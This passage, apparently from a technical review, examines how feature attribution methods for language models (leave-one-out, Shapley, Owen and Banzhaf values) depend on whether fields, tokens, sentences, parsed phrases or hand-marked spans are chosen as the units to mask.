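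The importance rankings for the language model and for XGBoost on Adult Income had a Spearman correlation of about 0.65, where 1 means identical rankings. Capital gains and marital status were important for both models. The language model relied more on occupation and education, while XGBoost relied more on numbers such as weekly working hours. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that language models tend to rely on fields whose text has a meaning they have already learned.

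*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) shuffled one column at a time between rows, rather than omitting it, and measured how much worse the predictions became. On a similar income task, Llama 3 models also relied on occupation considerably more than XGBoost did, so the result for occupation is probably not a side effect of omitting fields.

The agreement with XGBoost does not carry over to models without fine-tuning. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) replaced whole field values in three financial datasets and compared four language models with LightGBM, another tree-based model. The average Kendall's tau between the field rankings was 0.04 for company bankruptcies, 0.15 for loan repayment and −0.19 for expiring licences. Tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation, but not by enough to explain the gap. The language models had seen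 no examples from the tables and predicted only slightly better than chance, so there was little reason to expect them to rely on the same fields as LightGBM. Chaudhary and colleagues' model, by contrast, had been trained on the same kind of data as its XGBoost counterpart.

Chaudhary and colleagues list several limitations. The scores are approximate and depend on the sampling settings and on the decision to omit fields rather than replace them. They also do not show how fields interact. The method is slow because it needs hundreds of queries per row. The researchers tested one model on two datasets with few fields, and the list of answer tokens may need adjusting for each new task.

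### What to put in a field's place

Choosing the field as the unit leaves open what to put in its place. For the row "age:50 workclass:private", the main options for masking age are:

| Removal rule | Text the model receives | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Omit name and value | workclass:private | The effect of mentioning age at all |
| Hide only the value | age: workclass:private | The effect of filling in the age |
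| Write "unknown" | age:unknown workclass:private | The effect of knowing the age rather than being told that nobody recorded it |
| Draw another value | age:31 workclass:private | The effect of being 50 rather than another age |

Omission is the simplest rule, and language models seem to handle it fairly well. In *JoLT*, Shysheya, Bronskill and colleagues (2025) put a few example rows in the prompt and deleted 10% to 40% of the values at random. They then either omitted the affected fields or filled the gaps with the column's average or most common value. Both approaches worked about equally well on a wine dataset, and omission worked better on a car dataset. Without column names, filling the gaps worked better. Shysheya and colleagues suggest that the model uses the names to identify which information is present and which is missing.

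*Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024) tested TabuLa-8B, a language model trained on millions of tables, by removing up to five whole fields per dataset from its input, starting with the most important. The model's accuracy fell at about the same rate as an XGBoost model's did when that model had been trained to handle missing data. These results concern accuracy over many rows, and neither model had trained only on complete rows from a single table. TabSHAP removes about half of the fields in a typical query, a harsher test than removing a few.

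Hiding only the value leaves the column name in the text, while omitting the field removes both. The difference matters because a model with few examples gets some of its information from the names. When the TabuLa-8B study replaced the column names with labels such as "X1", accuracy fell by three to five percentage points with 16 example rows and hardly at all with 32. If the value is left blank in the colon format, the model could mistake the next column's name for the missing value.

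Replacing a field's value with "unknown" marks it as missing, but the word can itself be informative. For example, a medical test result may be missing because the doctor saw no need for the test. If the model has learned this, "unknown" suggests that the patient is healthy instead of removing information. Using "unknown" is therefore a good way to test how the model treats incomplete records, but it doesn't reliably measure how much the model relies on the test result.

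Drawing another value keeps the row complete, but the analyst has to decide where the value comes from. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three versions:

- A single reference value, such as the average age. A person of exactly average age then gets a score of zero for age, even if the model relies heavily on it.
- A value drawn from other rows without regard to the fields that remain, as in Burton and Al Moubayed's masker.
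- A value drawn from rows that match the remaining fields. If the row says that a person receives a pension, the substitute ages are mostly high.

The last two versions give the same scores only if the fields are independent. Suppose a model uses age and ignores pension status. Pension status gets no credit when the analyst draws the missing ages from all rows. It does get credit when the analyst draws them only from rows with the same pension status, because pension status helps predict the missing age. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general. An analyst checking what a model computes would want pension status to score zero, while someone studying how the fields relate to income might not.

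Replacing fields also takes more queries than omitting them. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) used four random orders of 21 loan fields and five background rows, each the average of a cluster of real applicants. Adding the fields one at a time takes 22 queries for each combination of order and background row, or 440 in total. Omission would take 88 queries with the same four orders, because it needs no background rows.

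A misleading replacement can reverse a conclusion, as *Beyond Correctness* (Sheem, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed for column names. The paper re-examined TabLLM, an earlier language-model classifier for serialized rows, and measured how well it ranked positive cases above negative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a credit dataset, swapping the names between columns lowered the score by 0.066, but replacing them with neutral labels raised it by 0.003. The swapped names therefore lowered the score because they misled the model, not because it needed the right names. On a bank dataset, neutral labels lowered the score by 0.089, whereas swapped names raised it by 0.032. These figures are for column names across whole datasets, but the same distinction between false and missing information applies to a value in one row. Replacing an age of 50 with 31 gives the model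 a false age as well as withholding the true one.

Under any of these rules, removing information sometimes reveals little. *LEMON* (Barlaug, 2021) explains models that decide whether two records, such as product listings, describe the same item. If the match score is already near zero, deleting a field leaves it there, so every field looks unimportant. Earlier work that Barlaug describes instead copies the value from the other record, to test whether the records would match if that field agreed. Barlaug developed this idea further and tested the resulting method by asking people to change a pair of records so that the model's decision flipped. For non-matching pairs, they succeeded 49% of the time with the new method's explanations and 15% with those from a standard version of LIME. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the gain is not due to the new removal rule alone.

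### Tables with many rows

When the input is a whole table, the unit can be a cell, a row or a column. A table with 50 rows and 8 columns has 400 cells, so the number of queries depends heavily on this choice. The units also measure different things, as a small table from Anvekar, Park and colleagues (2026), in *TraceBack*, shows:

| Energy source | Scalability | Cost per MWh | Efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
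| Hydropower | 3 | 40–70 | 70–90 |
| Wind | 5 | 20–40 | 30–45 |
| Solar | 4 | 30–50 | 15–20 |
| Geothermal | 2 | 50–80 | 90+ |

The task is to find the most efficient source that costs at most 50 and has a scalability of at least 3, and the answer is wind. Suppose a model follows these rules. Removing the hydropower row doesn't change the answer, so the row's leave-one-out score is zero. Blanking only hydropower's cost could change the answer, because hydropower is more efficient than wind and only its cost rules it out. Removing the whole cost column would have the same effect, but the column's score wouldn't show which cost mattered. Blanking the word "Wind" would also change the answer, but only because the name the model needs to give would be missing.

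Anvekar and colleagues prompt a language model to find the smallest set of cells that supports an answer, without masking anything. They then compare its choices with human labels for rows, columns and cells. This tests whether the cited cells justify the answer, not whether the answering model used them. Good labels are hard to get even for this test. When they checked 500 examples from an existing dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables, they found errors in 55% of the cell labels.

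Masking can reveal when a model is not using the table. *FREB-TQA* (2024) removes the relevant cells, or the entire table, to see whether a model can still answer from memory. It also moves the relevant rows to random positions, because tables are often sorted and a model may have learned, for example, that the candidate with the fewest votes is in the last row. Such shortcuts also complicate row-level masking, because deleting a row moves every row below it up by one, and the deleted row's score can include the effect of these new positions. Blanking the row's cells avoids this but leaves a strange empty row.

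For very large tables, the column may be the only practical unit to mask. In *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026) explained models that read databases of several linked tables. The databases had up to 140 columns, and the largest had about 41 million rows. To mask a column, they replaced every value in it with the column's average or most common value, then measured the mean change in the model's predictions. They never masked the identifiers that link tables, because that would change the structure of the database rather than the information in it.

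They also compared masking one column at a time with two ways of estimating Shapley values. The rankings agreed closely when the models predicted numbers, such as how many papers an author would publish, but less so when they predicted classes. Masking single columns was typically about nine times as fast as the quicker Shapley method. These were not language models, so the result may not carry over to tables written as text. If it does, masking single columns would be a less reliable substitute for Shapley values in classification, the task TabSHAP was built for.

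## How does a unit's score relate to the scores of its parts?

Analysts often score single tokens and then add up the scores within each field, as Burton and Al Moubayed did to rank fields. The total usually differs from the score the field would get if the analyst masked it as a whole. One reason is that masking single tokens can leave broken numbers and fragments that the model may misread. But the two scores would differ even if the model read every partly masked row sensibly, because the scoring methods divide joint effects differently among small units and large ones.

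With leave-one-out scoring, a field's score can differ from the sum of its tokens' scores. Suppose a field has two tokens, and the output score is 1 for the full row and 0 without the field, so the field scores 1. If either token alone has the same effect as both, as was nearly true of "Cocker" and "Spaniel", removing one changes nothing and each token scores 0. If the model needs both tokens, removing either one lowers the output score to 0, so each token scores 1 and their total is 2. A total of 0 can therefore mean that the model ignores the field or that the field contains the same information twice.

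### Shapley values of tokens and of fields

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's output on the full row and its output on the empty one. This makes them seem safer, but it fixes only the total for the row, not each field's share of it.

Suppose field A has two tokens, field B has one, and the model's output score is 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. When the analyst adds the tokens in a random order, the last one added gets all the credit. Each token is last in a third of the orders, so each scores 1/3 and A's tokens add up to 2/3. If the analyst adds whole fields instead, A is last in half of the orders and scores 1/2, even though the model is the same.

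The sum can also be too low. If the model's output requires B and either one of A's two tokens, B's Shapley value is 2/3 and A's tokens get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. As a whole field, A again scores 1/2.

| The output score is 1 if the row contains | Leave-one-out, A's tokens summed | Leave-one-out, A whole | Shapley, A's tokens summed | Shapley, A whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both tokens of A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
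| either token of A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B and both tokens of A | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| B and either token of A | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

For Shapley values, the sum is wrong only when A's effect depends on B.

### The general rule

Any output score is a sum of interaction terms, one for each set of tokens. The term *m(T)* is the part of the output score that appears only when all the tokens in *T* are present:

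$$m(T)=v(T)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{\varnothing\neq R\subsetneq T}m(R)$$

The same definition works for fields. In the invented income model, age alone raises the probability by 0.30 and education alone by 0.40, but together they raise it by only 0.50. Their interaction term is −0.20 because their effects overlap. A positive term means that the units' joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Game theorists call these terms dividends, and Kępczyński and Skibski (2025) use them in *Union Shapley Value* to compare several ways of scoring a group.

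Each term enters the output score when the last of its tokens arrives. In a random order, every token in *T* is equally likely to be last, so the Shapley value gives each of them *m(T)*/|*T*|. Adding up the tokens of field *G* gives the field a share of |*T* ∩ *G*|/|*T*|. If the analyst adds whole fields, the term enters when the last field containing any of *T* arrives. With *g(T)* for the number of fields that *T* touches, each of those fields gets a share of 1/*g(T)*. The summed score and the whole-field score Φ are therefore

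$$\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i=\sum_{T\cap G\neq\varnothing}\frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|}\,m(T),\qquad \Phi_G=\sum_{T\cap G\neq\varnothing}\frac{1}{g(T)}\,m(T)$$

A term that lies inside one field counts fully towards that field in both formulas. The formulas differ on interactions between fields, where a field with more tokens gets a larger share.

The income row shows how much this can matter. To keep the effects of fragments out of the arithmetic, suppose a field has no effect until all its tokens are present. The row has three tokens for age, four for work class and four for education. The last line of the table shows the result if the tokenizer splits education into ten tokens instead.

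| Units | age | workclass | education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fields | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.310 |
| Tokens, summed (3, 4 and 4 tokens) | 0.216 | 0.092 | 0.292 |
| Tokens, summed (3, 4 and 10 tokens) | 0.267 | 0.086 | 0.247 |

The change is small with four tokens, but with ten, education drops below age. Its score falls because its interactions with the other fields are negative on balance, and splitting it into more tokens gives it a larger share of them. As the number of tokens grew, its total would approach 0.18, its leave-one-out score. Token counts also vary from row to row, since unusual words and long numbers tend to need more tokens. Two people's summed scores for the same field can therefore differ partly because of spelling.

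### When the two scores agree

The summed score and the whole-field score agree if no interaction crosses a field boundary. They also agree if every interaction that crosses one involves the same number of tokens from each field it touches, such as one token from each of two fields. Otherwise, they agree only if the differences cancel.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, studied the same question for tabular models, with columns in place of tokens and groups of columns in place of fields. They proved that a group's score equals the sum of its columns' scores if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and columns in different groups are statistically independent. Independence matters because they fill in removed columns by averaging over values consistent with the remaining ones, so dependent columns interact even in an additive model. The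 same could happen with a language model if it guesses omitted fields from the ones that remain.

In Jullum and colleagues' simulations with ten columns, the gap between the two scores generally grew with the correlation between groups. Multiplying pairs of columns from different groups in a linear model did not by itself widen the gap. This matches the rule's prediction for interactions with one member in each group. They also report a large gap for one non-linear model with independent columns, although the rule predicts no gap for that model because all its interactions were also between pairs. Sampling error may be the cause, because they estimated the expected outputs from 1,000 random draws.

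Masking some fields whole and others token by token also changes the scores. Suppose an interaction needs all three tokens of age and all four of education. Age gets 3/7 of it if the analyst masks every token separately and sums the scores, and 1/2 if both fields are masked whole. If only age is masked whole, it is one of five units and gets 1/5. *Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley value* (Besner, 2021) discusses the general form of this effect, the Harsanyi paradox, in which people who join into a single bargaining unit can weaken their position against everyone else. An analyst who masks a table row by field and the surrounding instructions by word therefore puts the fields at a disadvantage wherever a positive interaction between them needs several words of the instructions.

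### Owen values: token scores that add up to the field score

The Owen value, introduced in 1977, gives token scores that are consistent with the field scores. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as a Shapley value that uses only the orders in which the members of each group follow one another. Once one token of a field arrives, the rest of that field must arrive before another field can begin. For token *i* in field *G*, this gives

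$$\text{Ow}_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{m(T)}{g(T)\,|T\cap G|}$$

The Owen value divides each interaction term equally among the fields it touches, then divides each field's share equally among that field's tokens in *T*. In the three-token example, B gets 1/2 and A's tokens get 1/4 each. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows that a group's Owen values always add up to the Shapley value of the whole group.

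The Owen value also needs fewer coalitions, because only one field at a time is partly masked while every other field is either whole or absent. For a row of 14 fields with five tokens each, calculating exact Owen values for the tokens in one field takes 2¹⁸, or 262,144, coalitions. Exact Shapley values for all 70 tokens would take 2⁷⁰, or more than 10²¹. Fragmented inputs such as "age:0" don't affect the field totals, which equal the scores from masking only whole fields, but they do affect how each total is divided among the field's tokens.

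Token scores can add up to their field's score and still be uninformative. Scores from the two-step Shapley value, which Miroshnikov and colleagues also discuss, add up too. This method scores each token using its own field alone, then divides the rest of the field's score equally among the field's tokens. Suppose a model uses the "50" in "age:50" only in combination with education. The age field has no effect alone, so its whole score is divided equally, and the colon gets as much as the "50", whereas the Owen value gives the whole score to the "50".

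SHAP's partition explainer extends the Owen value to a tree with more than two levels, and the shape of the tree affects the field totals. In Burton and Al Moubayed's tree, free text and table columns join only at the top. The free text therefore gets half the credit for an interaction between it and two columns, and each column gets a quarter, whereas three separate fields would get a third each. This may have influenced their finding that all-text models rely more on free text, because all-text models can have such interactions and an ensemble that averages a text model and a table model cannot.

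### Banzhaf values: what uniform sampling estimates

The difference of averages in TokenSHAP and TabSHAP estimates the Banzhaf value if the analyst draws the coalitions uniformly. For every coalition without unit *i*, there is exactly one other that differs only by containing it. The difference between the averages over all coalitions is therefore the average effect of adding *i*:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

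Adding a token brings in the term *m(T)* only if the other tokens in *T* are already present. This happens in one in every 2^(|*T*|−1) coalitions, so the token gets *m(T)*/2^(|*T*|−1).

In the three-token example, each token scores 1/4. The scores of A's tokens add up to 1/2, which is also A's score as a whole field. This follows from a property that Gevaert and Saeys (2024) call 2-efficiency in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*. Under 2-efficiency, if two units merge and the others stay as they are, the merged unit's score is the sum of the two old scores. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) notes that, among probabilistic values (weighted averages of a unit's effects over coalitions), only the Banzhaf value has this property.

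The property doesn't generally extend to three tokens. Suppose the row is a single field whose three tokens are all necessary. Each token scores 1/4, which makes 3/4 in total, but the whole field scores 1. Merging the tokens in two steps shows why:

1. Merging the first two tokens gives a unit that scores 1/2, the sum of their old scores. The third token's score also rises from 1/4 to 1/2, because it now needs only one other unit to be present instead of two.
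2. Merging this unit with the third token gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

Merging one field's tokens into a single unit, while leaving the rest of the row as tokens, makes an interaction that contains *k* of the field's tokens count 2^(*k*−1)/*k* times as much as before. This factor is 1 for two tokens, 2 for four and 3.2 for five.

Switching the whole row from tokens to fields can change the score of even a two-token field, because the other fields merge too. If a model needs both tokens of each of two fields, each token has a Banzhaf value of 1/8, so each field's tokens add up to 1/4. When the fields are scored as whole units, each gets 1/2. The symmetric Banzhaf value, another rule that Miroshnikov and colleagues describe, avoids this mismatch by using the Banzhaf value between fields and the Shapley value within them.

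*Dimensions of Power* (2026) points out that Banzhaf values also need not add up to the total effect of all units. In the three-token example, they add up to 3/4 instead of 1. The rescaling that Chaudhary and colleagues apply in TabSHAP hides any such gap, and it also means that the score of two merged fields no longer equals the sum of their separate scores. Even before rescaling, the two are only roughly equal, because the sample always includes the leave-one-out coalitions and so is not quite uniform.

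### Fields that repeat each other

The same arithmetic applies when the parts are fields and the larger unit is a group of fields. Two of the 14 input columns in the standard Adult Income table, education and education-num, record the same fact. For a master's degree, education contains the word "Masters" and education-num contains the number 14.

Suppose the income model receives both columns and can use either one equally well. Masking either one alone leaves the probability at 0.80, but masking both lowers it to 0.62.

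| Method | age | workclass | education and education-num |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, separate columns | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0 each |
| Leave-one-out, one unit | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.18 together |
| Shapley, separate columns | 0.157 | 0.097 | 0.173 each |
| Shapley, one unit | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.31 together |

When the two education columns are separate units, the model appears under leave-one-out not to use education at all, and education's lead over age in Shapley values shrinks from 0.11 to less than 0.02. The two columns' Shapley values add up to 0.347, but the pair gets 0.31 as a single unit, so the analyst can't recover the pair's score exactly by summing. Banzhaf values do add up here, with 0.16 for each column and 0.32 for the pair, because only two units are merged.

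Miroshnikov and colleagues describe the same problem in models with many dependent columns. The contribution of a useful fact is spread thinly over all the columns that carry it, so these columns rank lower and less useful independent columns rank higher.

A real language model might rely more on the word "Masters" than on the number 14, which means little without knowledge of the coding scheme. An analyst can check by masking the two columns separately and then together. If the separate drops don't add up to the joint drop, the columns interact. Checking every pair of 14 fields takes 106 queries: one for the full row, 14 with a single field missing and 91 with a pair missing.

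Besner proves that a merged unit's Shapley value equals the sum of its two parts' values if the parts do not interact in any coalition. The 106-query check covers only rows in which all the other fields are present, so it can detect an interaction but can't rule one out.

The same issue arises in prose. For the prompt about Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, FL, Miglani and colleagues suggest treating the city and state as one unit, and the name and pronoun as another. Their software library, Captum, does this with a feature mask, a setting that makes the program mask grouped features together and return one score for the group. Grouping also prevents contradictory prompts. With their substitutes, replacing only the city gives "Seattle, FL", and replacing only the name pairs "Sarah" with "his".

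Their published Shapley values nevertheless keep the city and state separate. For the model's prediction that Dave likes golf, the city scores 1.08 and the state 0.61. These add up to 1.69, but the pair could score differently as one unit, and they do not report that score. By contrast, a feature's Shapley values for the tokens of a fixed answer do add up to its value for the whole answer, because the tokens' log probabilities add up to the answer's log probability.

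### Choosing groups of fields

Jullum and colleagues' method, groupShapley, applies the Shapley formula to groups of columns instead of single columns. The resulting scores have all the usual Shapley properties at the level of groups. The method also takes much less computation, since going from 50 columns to five groups cuts the number of terms in the formula's sum by a factor of more than 10¹³.

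Jullum and colleagues propose two ways to group columns. An analyst can group them by meaning, so that a house-price model might have one group for location and another for luxury features such as a pool or wine cellar. Alternatively, a clustering algorithm can group them by how strongly they depend on each other. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard and that comparing several groupings of the same data may be informative.

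A typical clustering algorithm joins the most closely related columns first and continues until the remaining groups are less related than some threshold. The analyst must choose the threshold and the measure of dependence. Ordinary correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so Miroshnikov and colleagues use a measure based on mutual information, which is how much knowing one column reduces uncertainty about another.

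Any measure of correlation between columns describes the data, not the model. Working hours and hourly wage might be almost uncorrelated in a table, yet interact strongly in a model that multiplies them to estimate income. Two columns may also be closely correlated even though the model ignores one of them. If the removal rule is omission, grouping these two changes no scores but hides which column the model uses.

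A group score also hides effects that cancel. Suppose that in a loan model, a high income raises the probability of approval by 0.25 and large debts lower it by 0.20, with no interaction between them. Grouped as "finances", they score only 0.05, so the applicant would not learn that the debts counted heavily against the application. TabSHAP's output score has a related problem because it ignores direction. Income and debts would each get a positive leave-one-out score, but the pair would score close to zero because removing both would barely change the probabilities.

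Jullum and colleagues' main example shows how little we can learn about a group's members from its score. They trained a model on 10,302 car insurance records to predict whether a customer had made a claim, and put the columns into three groups: personal information, track record and car information. The personal information group contains 13 columns, including age, income, the number of children who drive and the distance to work.

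For one customer, a single mother with a 27-mile commute and two children who drive, personal information raised the predicted risk more than the other groups did. Jullum and colleagues find this unsurprising given the commute and the young drivers, but the group score doesn't show whether either was responsible. Another customer drove 42 miles to work, yet her personal information lowered the predicted risk. Either the commute had little effect on the prediction, or something else in the group outweighed it. Owen values for the 13 columns could help distinguish these possibilities while keeping the same total for the group.

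## How are units drawn in text that has no fields?

Columns give an analyst boundaries to start from, even if some columns are better merged. A vet's note or a restaurant review has only spaces, punctuation and grammar, so the analyst has to decide which of these mark the edge of a unit.

### Words, sentences and paragraphs

Splitting text at spaces gives words, the smallest units that mean something to most readers. *ICE* (2026), a study of how to test explanations, describes a drawback of smaller units: when a tokenizer cuts a word into many tokens, each token gets only a small part of the word's score. But the number of tokens doesn't predict how faithful the scores are. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early language model, expands Hindi text 8.1-fold and French text only 1.8-fold. Yet on the study's measure of faithfulness, scores from the same gradient-based method reached 66% for Hindi and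 15.8% for French.

Many words, such as "the" and "of", mean little on their own, so Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, score only content words and leave the rest in the text, much as a table masker can leave column names in place. This can miss small words that decide the meaning. Their method draws its units from nouns, names, verbs and adverbs. The parser it uses, spaCy, labels "not" as a particle, so "not" can't receive a score however much it changes the answer.

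For longer texts, sentences are a common choice. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) splits text at line breaks and then applies a standard sentence splitter. Sentences are attractive mainly because they require less computation than words. A 200-word note with 12 sentences has 4,096 coalitions of sentences but more than 10⁶⁰ coalitions of words. According to *TokenShapley* (2025), this is why ContextCite, which fits a linear model much as LIME does, mainly scores sentences. Paragraphs reduce the number of units further but are more likely to mix unrelated facts.

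An analyst can also combine token scores into sentence scores, but the result depends on whether the scores are added or averaged. The attribution-graph paper averages them, whereas Burton and Al Moubayed add them within each field. If one word in a ten-word sentence scores 0.30 and the others score zero, the sentence gets 0.30 as a sum and 0.03 as an average. Averaging gives a decisive word less weight in a long sentence. Masking the whole sentence at once avoids this choice.

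Removing even a whole sentence may have little effect if the model has already learned its content. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested several methods on biographies by removing the sentences each method selected. The effect was limited for every method because models can write plausible text from memory. This problem should be smaller for a private clinical note than for a famous person's biography.

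### Phrases from a grammatical parse

A constituency parser can find units between the word and the sentence by dividing a sentence into nested phrases. For example, it splits "The movie was not good" into the noun phrase "The movie" and the verb phrase "was not good". Masking the whole verb phrase keeps "not" together with the word it negates. Because phrases are nested, the analyst still has to choose which level of nesting to use. *SCAR* (2025) uses phrases like these, as well as tokens and sentences, to divide a reward among the parts of a language model's output. MExGen, a method that starts with coarse units and refines them, can also use phrases.

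A dependency parser instead links each word to the word it depends on. In the same sentence, "was" is at the top of the tree, "movie", "not" and "good" are on the second level, and "the" is below "movie". Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SyntaxShap*, used this tree to limit the coalitions in a Shapley-style calculation. Their method works down the levels:

1. It adds "was" to an empty sentence. The change in the output score is the score for "was".
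2. It adds "not" to five coalitions: the empty sentence, "was", "movie was", "was good" and "movie was good". The average change is the score for "not". "Movie" and "good" get their scores in the same way.
3. It adds "the" to the nine coalitions available from the levels above, from the empty sentence to "movie was not good".

An ordinary Shapley calculation would add each of the five words to 16 coalitions. With *C*ᵢ for the coalitions that word *i* joins, the SyntaxShap score is

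$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{S\in C_i}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

A variant, SyntaxShap-W, divides this score by the word's level, on the assumption that words near the top matter more.

SyntaxShap's tree restricts which words can be absent together, but it doesn't group words into phrases. "Not" and "good" get separate scores, and the method still removes one while keeping the other. If the tokenizer splits a word, each piece gets its own place in the tree and its own score. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes SyntaxShap differently, as evaluating "descending order" as a single unit in the prompt "sort the list in descending order". Under the original definition, "descending" depends on "order" and is one level lower in the tree, so the method scores "order" using only prompts without "descending".

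Under this restriction, the main verb's score comes from a single comparison, between the verb alone and no text at all. If the verb matters only in combination with its object, the object gets the credit. The scores also may not add up to the model's output. The restricted coalitions must be responsible, because ordinary Shapley values add up for any model, though Amara and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the non-linearity of language models.

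Amara and colleagues tested SyntaxShap on next-word prediction with GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, both weak models by current standards. They kept the highest-scoring half of each sentence and measured how far the probabilities of the model's ten most likely next tokens fell, with a smaller drop being better.

| Method | Mistral 7B: negation | Mistral 7B: general facts | Mistral 7B: stories | GPT-2: negation | GPT-2: general facts | GPT-2: stories |
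|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.574 | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.577 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.591 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.684 | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.251 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
| SHAP's partition explainer | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.667 | 0.462 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.350 | 0.357 |
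| SyntaxShap-W | 0.449 | 0.674 | 0.637 | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.414 |

One of the two SyntaxShap versions does best in every test on Mistral 7B, but leave-one-out does best in every test on GPT-2. On Mistral, leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values do worse than random scores, which may point to a problem with how those methods worked on that model. On GPT-2, where they clearly work, using the tree doesn't improve the results.

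In another test, Amara and colleagues used 22 sentences in which Mistral 7B ignored a negation, for example by completing "A father is not a" with "father". They expected the negation to get a low score, but SyntaxShap ranked it as the most important word in more than 80% of cases. They conclude that faithful explanations need not match human expectations. The ranking could also come from the method itself, because "not" is high in the tree and SyntaxShap mostly tests it in sentences with few other words.

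SyntaxShap is poorly suited to notes and reviews. Amara and colleagues tested it only on single English sentences of at most 15 tokens, partly because longer ones required too much computation. They suggest running the method on each sentence of a longer text, but this could miss links between sentences. The method also depends on a correct parse, and veterinary notes contain shorthand such as "abdo palp NAD" (nothing abnormal on feeling the abdomen). Amara and colleagues left SyntaxShap out of the comparison in their 2025 paper because it explains the probability of a single token rather than a full response.

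### Spans marked by a person

A person can draw unit boundaries that follow the meaning of a particular text. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool in which the user starts with words, sentences or paragraphs and then selects phrases to separate from the rest. The units can't overlap. For each masked text, the tool collects ten responses from the model, and the output score is the share that meet a chosen condition, such as containing "no". The tool then estimates a Shapley value for each unit with Lundberg and Lee's weighted linear fit.

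Boyle and colleagues' main example is a prompt that asks GPT-4o mini whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant's only signature dish is steak tartare, and the customer doesn't like raw meat. The model correctly advises against it. When the units are sentences, the two highest-scoring ones contain the relevant facts, but the user can't tell whether the model's answer depends on tartare being the only dish. The user then isolates spans such as "specialize in steak tartare", "signature" and "only dish". These get high scores, and the explanation's fidelity rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

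Fidelity here is an area based on deletion and insertion curves. CafGa plots the change in the prediction, so a large area for deletion is good. The horizontal axis shows the share of words removed, not the share of units, to avoid favouring large groups, but this gives small units an advantage. Suppose that removing a few decisive words from a 60-word text changes the answer completely. If they are removed as part of a 15-word sentence, the change is complete once a quarter of the text is removed, and the area is 0.875. If they form a three-word span, the area is 0.975. The rise to 0.96 suggests that the user isolated the right words, but single words might have scored just as well, and Boyle and colleagues give no figure for them.

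High scores for the right spans only partly support the user's conclusion that the model reasoned correctly. A model that reacts separately to "only dish" and to the customer's dislike of raw meat could produce similar scores without connecting the two. Masking the spans separately and together would show whether their effects interact.

Boyle and colleagues also ran a user study in two stages. In the first, ten people used CafGa to explain a model's answers on five kinds of task. Six had experience with machine learning, four were novices, and none had worked with this type of explanation. On a scale from 1 to 7, the novices gave the tool 3.0 for ease of use and the experts gave it 5.0. Both groups found it helpful for understanding the model, with averages of 6.3 and 5.8.

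In the second stage, four other experts compared ten sets of three explanations: one made by a first-stage participant, one from MExGen and one from PartitionSHAP, SHAP's partition explainer. From each set, they chose the explanation that most helped them understand the model's reasoning and judge whether it was correct.

| Task | Hand-made | MExGen | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a short passage | 63% | 38% | 0% |
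| Sentiment of reviews | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Finding errors in a prompt | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Questions about long articles | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| All tasks | 64% | 28% | 8% |

Hand-made explanations did best on questions that combine several facts. Boyle and colleagues suggest that people can separate the clauses that state each fact, while automatic methods form groups that make little sense to a reader.

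Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is very small. The percentages fit a total of 36 choices, of which hand-made explanations won 23, MExGen 10 and PartitionSHAP 3. Guessing would give each about 12, so the preference is probably real for these judges and texts. But the choices aren't independent, since the same four people judged the same few explanations. The three kinds of explanation also differed in more than their units.

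Hand-made units aren't more faithful just because people prefer them. Someone who expects the model to use certain words can isolate those words and leave everything else in large blocks. Suppose a user thinks a model judged a restaurant on its food, and so leaves the passage about service as one unit. If "the waiter was rude" lowers the output score by 0.25, "but brought us free dessert" raises it by 0.20, and the two don't interact, the passage gets −0.05. The food then seems to matter most because of how the user drew the units. The judges may share the user's expectations and find the result helpful.

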